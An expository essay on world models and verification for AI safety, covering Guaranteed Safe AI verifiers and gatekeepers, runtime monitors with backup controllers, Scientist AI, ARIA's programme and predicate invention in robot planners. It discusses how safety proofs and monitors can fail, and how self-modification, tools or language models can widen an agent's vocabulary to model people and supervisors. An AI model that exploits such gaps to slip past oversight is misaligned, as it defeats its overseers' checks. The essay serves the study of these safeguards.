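A skill may be harder to remove than a set of facts. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data included. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the model was still better at such attacks than its predecessor.

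The small drop has at least two possible explanations. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with further training, so the model may have learned much of the relevant knowledge before the filtering began. The other explanation resembles the 333 example. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming ability, and someone who understands code well can work out where it is likely to fail. Training a model of this size from scratch on filtered data would help separate the two explanations.

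### How a fixed vocabulary grows

The containment argument also assumes that the vocabulary never grows. Even if a designer guarantees this for the planner, the assumption can fail in the surrounding system.

An agent that modifies itself is the clearest case. Suppose the delivery robot includes a routine like SkillWrapper's, which adds a variable whenever the current ones can't explain a failure. A few unexplained delays in the corridor could lead it to add a variable that tracks people. This could happen even if the planner has no goal of tracking people, because the routine adds variables only to improve predictions. An exclusion therefore has to cover every part of the software that can change the model. Arbital's entry on behaviorist genies calls for a test that can screen all the AI's potential self-modifications and subprograms.

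Tools can widen the vocabulary with little change to the robot's own model. Suppose the robot can ask a building service which of two routes to take, and the service predicts where staff will be from their calendars. The robot's model gains one variable, *recommended-route*, with two values. Its value can depend on everything the service has learned about the staff, so a robot that follows the advice is acting on a model of people. Restricting the answer to one bit limits how much information each call returns, but not what that information is about. A learned bottleneck can leak similarly when a variable with a harmless name carries something else.

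If the designers let the robot ask a language model to rank its plans, the robot's abilities expand much more. The language model learned from text about people, so its ranking can reflect how staff or supervisors are likely to react, even if the question mentions only routes and parcels. Mateusz argues more generally that a model's abilities may expand when developers build it into a larger system, and that the abilities of the whole system determine its effects.

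An engineer applying the containment argument therefore has to examine the vocabulary of every component that can affect the choice of action. This is manageable for a delivery robot with a short written model, no network connection and no way to rewrite its own software. But if an agent searches the web or consults a language model, the combined vocabulary includes nearly everything people have written about, even things its planner leaves out.

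## Safety proofs and the world models they rest on

Containment depends on what a world model leaves out. A safety proof needs the opposite: a model that covers everything that could lead the agent to break a rule. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of highly capable AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees, just as the makers of aircraft and medical devices must meet strict safety standards. Their framework has three parts:

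- The world model predicts what would happen in the world if the AI gave a particular output.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier uses the world model to check the output against the specification. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The AI's output takes effect only if the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box. A shield applies the same check using a small, finite model. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the idea to self-driving cars, household robots, medical diagnosis and plans for stabilising the climate.

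Coarser variables in the world model can make a specification easier to state and prove, but they may make the predictions less accurate. Some concepts, such as harm, are hard to define in logic. One option is to write the rule in logic and use a neural network to detect when the concept applies. The network then acts as a labelling function, and the proof depends on its labels being correct.

### Six levels of world model

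Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. People have more control over the variables at higher levels.

| Level | World model | Who chooses the variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI's design | Training, if the network represents the world at all |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Training |
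| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models scientists have written | Software, in a form people can compare with their own models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | People or software, subject to the experts' approval |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | People or software, with a proof that links the variables to physical states |
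| 5 | None; the rule must hold in every possible world | The author of the rule, who needs only the variables it mentions |

Level 5 suits only narrow rules, although it sounds the most ambitious. "The controller never requests a speed above one metre per second" can hold in every possible world because it concerns only the controller's output, but "The robot never hits anyone" can't, because it also depends on what happens around the robot. Designers can mix levels in one system, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

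A language model that writes world models as programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit those programs.

### Sound abstractions

An abstraction is sound if it allows everything the real system can do, though it may also allow things the system can't do. Whenever the real system takes one step from any detailed state, the coarse model must include the coarse description of the result among its possible next states.

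Suppose a robot's battery holds between 0 and 100 units, and each drive uses between 1 and 10. A coarse model has two states, *charged* (above 20 units) and *low* (20 or below). In a sound version, a charged robot may be *charged* or *low* after a drive, and a low one stays *low*. A version in which a charged robot always stays *charged* is unsound, because a robot with 25 units can drop to 15.

If we add the rule that the battery must never be low away from the charger, the verifier has to reject every drive under the sound two-state model, even for a robot with 90 units. Adding a third state for charges above 30 solves this, because no single drive from that state can end at 20 or below.

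A sound model therefore doesn't need a variable for every cause. A model that allows the delivery robot to slip on any trip can be sound without a variable for wetness, but the designer must know that slips are possible. Soundness also depends on the detailed description the designer started from. If a worn battery can lose 15 units in one drive, the three-state model is unsound, and rechecking the proof won't reveal it. At level 4 the detailed description is physics, which removes most doubts of this kind, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense.

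### How small errors add up

A model can also come with an estimate of how often it is wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the rule holds for n steps if the model is right. The rule then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000. A robot that takes one step per second reaches 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To be 99% sure that the rule holds for an eight-hour shift, the engineers would need ε below about one in 2.9 million.

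The bound is pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a violation. Finding ε is a harder problem. To be 95% confident by testing alone that ε is at most one in 2.9 million, engineers would need to compare the model with reality for about 2,400 hours without finding an error. But if they ran the robot for 2,400 hours and it never broke the rule, they could make the same claim about its shifts without any model.

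The proof saves work if engineers can reuse the tested model for many controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues count this reuse among the framework's benefits. But reuse is risky because a new controller may steer towards situations where the model is less accurate, as the planner did in Aguilar Martín's war game.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a system for a short period, after which it must pass again or stop. Short periods alone don't improve the overall bound, since ten periods at 0.90 each still multiply to about 0.35. They help if the system can notice an error between checks and recover. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one such design. The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks whether a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety from there. If not, the backup takes over at once.

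### People as sets of allowed behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for every behaviour in the set.

For example, a designer might assume that a person in a corridor can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, and require the robot to be stationary before anyone can touch it. From its full speed of one metre per second, the robot takes a second to stop and rolls half a metre. A person could walk 1.5 metres in that second, so the robot has to begin braking when anyone is within 2 metres, even someone standing still and facing away. It can therefore never pass a person at full speed in a corridor two metres wide, though at a quarter of that speed it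 needs only about 0.4 metres of clearance.

If the designer also allows for people who run at six metres per second, the full-speed distance grows to 6.5 metres. The proof no longer applies if the designer assumes that nobody runs and someone does. Forecasting what each person will probably do would let the robot work faster, but the rule would then depend on the forecast.

### Criticisms and replies

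The most detailed written criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes some of the same points in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Both object that a proof covers only the model. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. By one analysis, even perfect code would remove only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

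Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model of the world and proposes a second safeguard. A monitor compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings and hands control to a backup when the two diverge. This works for errors that the sensors can detect in time to recover, but not if the first detectable error is the accident itself, or if the sensors miss the problem, as an ordinary camera largely did with Kim and colleagues' overheating wax.

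Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is true, and it gives critics something definite to check, but the assumptions may still be wrong.

Another objection is that nobody can measure the starting conditions. Dickson points out that researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be enough for the proof. This answers the objection wherever people know the range of the unknown quantity and some useful plan is safe throughout it. The delivery robot has no such plan for its short route, because a model that starts from "wet or dry" can't rule out a slip.

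The objection that the world is too complex to model is harder to settle. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to prevent machines that make DNA from producing dangerous sequences, but Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

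In reply, Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it is overcautious in the same way as the robot that brakes for everyone. Ammann's reply shows that a whole-body simulation isn't always necessary, but not that a reliable test is feasible. Hatfield-Dodds stresses how much of human biology is still unknown, and Dickson notes that a sequence could do harm in ways other than as a virus.

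Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in variables that nobody can read, so the argument doesn't show that experts would have a model they could audit.

Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It suits power grids, supply chains and other areas where the science is well understood. These limits exclude much of what language-model agents now do.

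### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple set out to apply the framework at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its original plan was to show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

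The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools, but Dalrymple now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved its £18 million to the tools themselves, which help people and AI systems write models and check proofs.

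ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. It said AI progress had disproved an assumption behind the call, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and wrote a second programme thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also gives a political reason, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million.

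These reasons do not include any failure of proofs in physical settings, but the programme has postponed the test most relevant to the critics' objections. Software is an easier case because the variables in a model of a program correspond to values in a computer's memory, so their grounding is nearly exact. In HACMS, an earlier American military programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. People still had to decide which kinds of attack to model.

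In the new thesis, Ammann proposes a "meta-ontology", a common mathematical language in which experts and AI agents can define the variables for each application and combine the resulting models. It would handle discrete and continuous quantities, probabilities, and sets of possibilities. Designers would fix this language but not the variables, which could differ between applications.

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with modelling. The thesis partly supports this prediction. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

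### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that learns its own theories but states them in terms people can read. Scientist AI, as they call it, answers questions and has no goals of its own. One part generates causal theories, each with a list of variables and of which ones affect which. It weights a theory in proportion to

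2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data under the theory

so a shorter theory starts with more weight. The other part, the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions by approximating the average over all the theories.

Averaging over theories guards against confident mistakes. Suppose one theory, with a weight of 0.8, implies that the delivery robot can't slip today, while another, weighted 0.2, gives a slip a 50% chance. The average risk is 10%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would block the trip. A system that kept only the leading theory would predict no risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a planner using an overconfident model can chase "false treasures", rewards that exist only in the model.

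Averaging doesn't help if no theory includes the hazard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training can miss good theories and suggest that the system at least consider every theory scientists have already proposed. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on short theories about particular subjects.

Short causal theories in words or equations should be easy to follow, but the inference machine's answers often won't be. Bengio and colleagues compare the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but still judges a splash by intuition. If no compact theory fits the data, a theory could contain an opaque neural network as a last resort. The designers must also choose the language in which the system writes its theories, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

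Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Predictor that learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas a language model learns to predict which words come next. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* explains that the Predictor's training data would use one syntax for verified facts and another for people's claims. A user could then ask whether the diamond is in the vault, rather than what a person would say about it.

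Bengio presents this as a partial solution to the human simulator problem that Christiano and colleagues feared, since the system may still not reveal information it has. The verified facts also come only from cases that people can check, as does the reporter's training data.

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical safety case and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The guarantees in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) concern goals that might arise inside the Predictor, but they don't stop anyone from building it into an agent. Hatfield-Dodds had raised this problem for tools in general, noting that a short loop that repeatedly asks a tool for the best next action and carries it out is an agent.

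### Verifying a model as the agent learns it

Scientist AI keeps the world model separate from any agent. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) instead proposes that the agent learn a model and verify it at the same time. In this proposal, a foundation world model is a lasting model that an agent can reuse across tasks and that includes a measure of its own reliability. The agent estimates how far its learned states depart from the real environment and updates the estimate as it gathers data.

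Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. It has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut with a high expected reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model proposes a revised specification and writes a small program that models the change. Software called a model checker then searches all of the program's possible states for rule violations. The language model uses any counterexample to revise the program, and the robot acts on the result and collects more data.

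Such a system could add named variables as it needs them. Delgrange offers a research agenda, not an experiment, and warns that the programs may be inconsistent, repeated checking may be slow, and errors in the specification or the abstraction may grow. The model checker also compares the program with the specification, not with the warehouse, so a program that omits forklifts can pass every check. Only the reliability estimate could then keep the robot from taking the shortcut.

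## Adding new variables to a named vocabulary

Delgrange proposes an agent that adds named variables as it needs them, and researchers have built simple versions. Their systems begin with a few named variables, or none, and add one when the current set fails. The designer doesn't have to foresee every variable the agent will need, and people can still read the list of variables. But every addition changes a model that people may already have checked and attached rules to.

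### Keeping old beliefs when a new possibility appears

A standard Bayesian learner starts with a fixed list of possibilities, assigns a probability to each, and uses evidence to raise some and lower others. It can't discover a possibility missing from the list, because that possibility never gets any probability. Economists say that such a learner is unaware of the missing possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

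Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive a rule for updating beliefs when the vocabulary grows. One of their examples is Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck or for turning back but not for finding a new continent. In another, the new element is a link between familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that mosquitoes breeding in the bowls spread yellow fever.

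Under their rule, the new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so the odds between any two old possibilities E and F stay the same:

P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F)

Suppose the delivery robot expects 75% of its trips to be on time and 25% to be late, odds of 3 to 1. It then learns that a trip can also end in a slip. If it gives slips a probability of 20%, the other two outcomes share the remaining 80%, split 60% and 20% to keep the odds at 3 to 1. The rule doesn't determine the probability of a slip, which is the number that matters most for a hazard. That probability has to come from data or someone's judgement.

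Sometimes a discovery splits an existing possibility into parts instead of adding a new one. The probabilities of the parts must then add up to the original probability. If the robot expected 10% of short trips to end in a slip, it must still expect slips on wet floors and slips on dry floors to total 10% of short trips.

A discovery often comes with evidence that changes the odds of outcomes already on the list. If the robot first learns about slips on a rainy morning, when the corridor is also crowded, it should expect more late trips that day. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a more general rule that expands the list and also updates on the evidence in the ordinary way. Karni and Vierø's rule is the special case with no such evidence. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), later work by Karni and Vierø covers people who know that they may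 be unaware of something. A robot built that way could reserve some probability for outcomes not on its list, and so be more careful.

### An agent that asks which variable it is missing

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, built an agent that starts with only some of the relevant variables and actions and learns the rest from an expert. The expert knows the complete model but gives advice only when the agent's results are worse than a set tolerance allows, some time has passed since the last advice, and a better action was available. Even then, it says only that a different action would have been better in the last step, whereas a full description of the situation might involve dozens of variables missing from the agent's vocabulary.

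The agent can discover that its model is too small in three ways:

- The expert recommends an action that the agent didn't know existed.
- Two pieces of advice conflict. On Monday the expert prefers the short route and on Tuesday the long one, though both days look identical to the agent. The agent asks which variable differed, and the expert names one.
- The same described state produces two different rewards. Innes and Lascarides assume that rewards aren't random, so the agent knows that a variable is missing and asks for it.

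They considered representing the unknown part of the world with unnamed hidden states instead. They rejected this partly because an agent can't explain its decisions, or ask an expert for help, using variables that mean nothing to people.

Because the agent's old records contain no values for a new variable, the agent discards its raw counts but keeps the conclusions it drew from them as starting assumptions. For each old variable, it had assigned probabilities to different sets of influencing variables. It now moves 10% of that probability to sets that also include the new variable and leaves the relative odds among the old sets unchanged, as Karni and Vierø's rule would. It also keeps its estimates of how good each state is, so in effect it assumes that the new variable doesn't affect them until experience shows otherwise. This is risky when the new variable describes a hazard.

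Innes and Lascarides prove that however little the agent knows at the start, its average shortfall from the best possible reward eventually comes within the expert's tolerance. The main condition is that every variable matters to some decision under the best policy.

The agent learned near-optimal behaviour on two standard test problems, and did so faster than a version that started afresh after every discovery. In Coffee-Robot, a robot buys coffee for its owner and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The problem has six true-or-false variables and four actions, and the agent began with one of each. Factory has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action, and the agent began with one variable and four actions.

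With a more tolerant expert, the Coffee-Robot agent typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella. Its results were already good enough, so the expert had no reason to mention one. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the average loss but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn of every variable.

The expert in these experiments is cooperative and never wrong, and Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work. If a real supervisor gave contradictory advice by mistake, the agent would look for a variable that doesn't exist. The agent can also observe a new variable as soon as it hears of it, whereas an engineer with a physical robot would first have to build a labelling function.

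### One cycle of predicate invention

In predicate invention, software, rather than an expert, creates the new predicates. Tom Silver and colleagues established the approach in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022). Their program starts with only the predicates needed to state the goal, then repeatedly adds whichever candidate most improves a score for how well planning would go. In a task with blocks, the first predicate it adds is one a person would call *holding*, which stops the planner from considering plans that stack a block before picking it up. The third is in effect *hand-empty*, after which planning succeeds.

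*Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) calls this approach "define-then-select" because each candidate is fully defined before the program chooses among them. Its own method trains a neural classifier for each candidate, then selects among them.

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, use a language model to propose the candidates. One of their simulated robots has to fill jugs at a tap and boil the water without spilling any. A full cycle goes like this:

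1. The robot makes a plan with its current model, carries it out and spills water.
2. A language model reads the recordings and proposes new predicates. Each is a short Python function that returns true or false for a given scene, and it can put questions about the camera image to a vision-language model.
3. Software applies every candidate to the recordings and marks the moments when something changed. The language model suggests causes for each kind of change, such as a running tap with no jug under it, and the software estimates how long each cause takes to act.
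4. A search adds predicates one at a time. It keeps those that make the recordings more probable, with a penalty for each extra predicate and for complicated rules.
5. The robot plans again with the larger vocabulary.

The score in step 4 rewards explaining what happened, while Silver and colleagues' score rewards efficient planning. Choosing variables by either score can leave out one that matters for safety.

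### Results so far

Liang and colleagues trained their system on one or two tasks in each of five simulated environments, then tested it on 50 new tasks with more objects and harder goals. It solved nearly all the tasks in three environments and over 80% in the other two, after at most three rounds of practice. A hierarchical reinforcement-learning system did worse even with about 1,000 times as much interaction. In four of the five environments, the learned vocabulary did at least as well as a hand-written one.

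SkillWrapper, from Yang and colleagues, gives GPT-5 images of a successful attempt and a failed one that SkillWrapper's current predicates don't distinguish, and prompts it for a predicate that does. SkillWrapper keeps the new predicate only if it also helps explain the other recorded attempts. The table gives results from a simulated kitchen with 50 tasks, including ten impossible ones for which the right response was to find no plan.

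| Source of the variables | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert, with the operators | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| The simulator's eight built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Language model inventing predicates in batches | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| None; a vision-language model picks each action | 46% | 14% | 20% |

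The built-in predicates had an advantage because their true values came straight from the simulator. But none of them recorded whether an object had something on top of it, so the planner kept trying to take objects from the bottom of a stack. SkillWrapper invented a predicate that did.

The last column is the closest these experiments come to a safety measure, because it shows how often a planner relies on something the world doesn't allow. However, a planner can also score well by making few plans. A version of SkillWrapper that explored at random also recognised every impossible task, but only because it had learned too little to plan much at all. On a physical robot arm, SkillWrapper recognised 67% of the impossible tasks, compared with 47% for the expert's model.

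*Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds predicates without using a language model. The agent predicts the result of every step. When something happens that it didn't predict, it builds new rules and predicates from logical templates. When a predicted change fails to happen, it deletes the rule responsible. In a small game about crossing a grid without touching lava, the agent reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, first succeeded in episode 129. The agent had to see a death before it could build a rule about dying, which is harmless in a game.

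*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, an agent that reuses the predicates and operators it invents. A language model writes the operators in PDDL and writes Python functions that check whether each predicate is true. After learning to pick up a key and unlock a door in two simple levels, the agent used about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each of three harder levels that combined the skills, compared with about 120,000 for WorldCoder, which writes a single detailed simulator. TheoryCoder-2 solved two of the three levels, and no other system solved both. However, it needs a text description of every object, and the researchers expect less familiar environments to require learning by trial and error.

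Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* that language models may also propose incomplete sets of predicates for unfamiliar tasks. In their system, UniPred, a language model proposes predicates, and these proposals guide the training of neural classifiers on recorded demonstrations. The language model then uses the training error to revise its proposals. UniPred succeeded two to four times as often as methods that rely on prompting alone.

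### Adding "wet" to the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot has made 100 trips along the short route, slipped on ten of them, and stored a photograph of the corridor from each trip. Its three variables often have the same values for trips with a slip as for trips without one. A language model compares the photographs and proposes two predicates, *wet* ("the floor reflects the ceiling lights") and *trolley-in-view*. Software then applies both to all 100 photographs.

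*Wet* is true of 20 of the 100 trips, including all ten that ended in a slip. *Trolley-in-view* is true of 30 trips, and three of those ended in a slip, the same 10% as for the rest. Knowing only that 10% of trips end in a slip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each trip. Knowing whether the floor is wet reduces the average to 0.20 bits, a saving of about 27 bits over 100 trips. Knowing whether a trolley is in view saves nothing. If the software requires each new predicate to save more than 10 bits, it keeps *wet* and drops *trolley-in-view*.

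The number of states doubles from 400 to 800, but most of what the robot has learned carries over. Battery use and the tray don't depend on wetness, so their tables stay the same. Only the table for position needs new estimates, which come from the photographs. The chance of a slip is 50% on wet days and zero on dry ones, which averages to the old 10%. The planner now takes the short route on dry days and the long one on wet days.

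Without the photographs, the robot would be in the same position as Innes and Lascarides's agent. It would start by assuming a 10% chance of a slip whether the floor was wet or dry, and would have to try the short route again to learn how the chance differs between the two.

### Who approves a new variable

In Innes and Lascarides's system, the expert supplies every variable, so a person could approve each one before the agent uses it. Systems that invent predicates usually select them by score, though people still set some limits in advance. For example, Yang and colleagues ask in their prompt for predicates that someone could check by looking at the scene, and rule out vaguer ones such as whether an object is graspable.

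Human approval looks practical with so few variables. SkillWrapper ended up with nine predicates in the kitchen, six on one physical robot and twelve on another, each with a one-sentence description. A reviewer could read all of them in a few minutes and look at images where each was true or false. The designer would also have to enforce any deliberate exclusion at this step, for example by rejecting *supervisor-annoyed* however much it improved the robot's plans. None of these studies measured whether reviewers would catch a bad variable.

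### Does the name match what the variable detects?

Yang and colleagues checked GPT-5's true-or-false labels against the images by hand. The labels were right 86.7% of the time on the first physical robot and 98.5% on the second. On the first robot, four of the six predicates were always labelled correctly, while *gripper-empty* and *holding* were right only 60% of the time and caused all the planning failures. These errors came from a sponge that was nearly the same colour as the background.

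Accuracy also depended on the lighting and the objects in the scene. In heavy shadow, the label for whether a knife was in a container dropped from 98% to 73% accuracy. When the researchers swapped in new objects, the label for whether something was stacked on a plate dropped from 100% to 73%, because the model could mistake a small plate for a saucer. The percentages are rough because the tests used few images, but the tests show that a variable with a sensible name can become less accurate when the lighting changes.

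In one environment, TheoryCoder-2 wrote predicate functions that wrongly assumed an open door would disappear from the list of objects. Anyone reading the code could find that mistake, but the predicate's name would give no hint of it. Ahmed and colleagues also say that there is no systematic way to score the quality of the variables their system invents.

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues' agent avoids misleading names by using bare labels such as *p5*, which the researchers interpreted as "moving into lava" after reading its definition. Drew McDermott similarly advised using names like G0034. But readers must then work out what each label means, and this agent had 28 invented definitions for one small game.

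### Rules written before the variable existed

Unlike retraining a latent state, adding *wet* doesn't change what the old variables mean, so a rule about the battery still works. But a rule that used another variable as a stand-in for wetness may need revising. If the designer closed the short route on Tuesdays because cleaners mop it then, the rule closes the route even on Tuesdays when the floor is dry and leaves it open on Thursdays when the floor is wet. Someone should restate the rule in terms of *wet* and recompute any shield built on the old model. Until then, the planner will avoid wet floors only because slips cause delays.

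Overlapping variables cause another difficulty. SkillWrapper doesn't filter out synonyms or opposites, and on one robot it invented both *lid-off* and *closed* for the same jar. A rule against tilting the jar when *lid-off* is true can fail if *lid-off* is wrongly marked false, even while *closed* is correctly marked false. None of these experiments tested whether an existing safety rule still worked after a new variable was added.

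### Hazards that don't spoil a plan

A system that adds variables to make its plans work can miss hazards that don't stop the plans from working. SkillWrapper, for example, compares successful attempts with failed ones. If a robot scratches a shelf while putting a cup on it, the attempt counts as a success, and nothing prompts the system to add a variable for the scratch unless the scratch interferes with a later skill. Yang and colleagues found that most of their predicates arose because some skill could not succeed without them.

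Liang and colleagues' system missed a hazard that did affect its task. Water could spill if there was no jug under the tap or if the jug was already full. The system learned only the first cause, which partly explains why it didn't solve every boiling task. The researchers noticed this when they looked into the failures. None of the studies, including this one, was designed to measure how many hazards a system would miss.

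The penalty for extra variables also allows more accidents, because it delays adding variables that would help predict them. With a penalty of 10 bits, the delivery robot would add *wet* after about 37 trips and four slips. Suppose that someone is in its way on 10% of trips, and it hits them on one in 100 of those. *Person-ahead* would save so few bits per trip that the robot would add it only after about 3,000 trips and three collisions. If the robot's records don't count collisions as failures, collisions would never lead it to add the variable.

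Designers can avoid waiting for accidents by writing known hazards into the vocabulary from the start and exempting them from the score. Predicate invention would then only have to find the hazards that nobody listed. To find those, the robot still needs some record of harm, such as a bump-sensor reading or a complaint from the person it hit.
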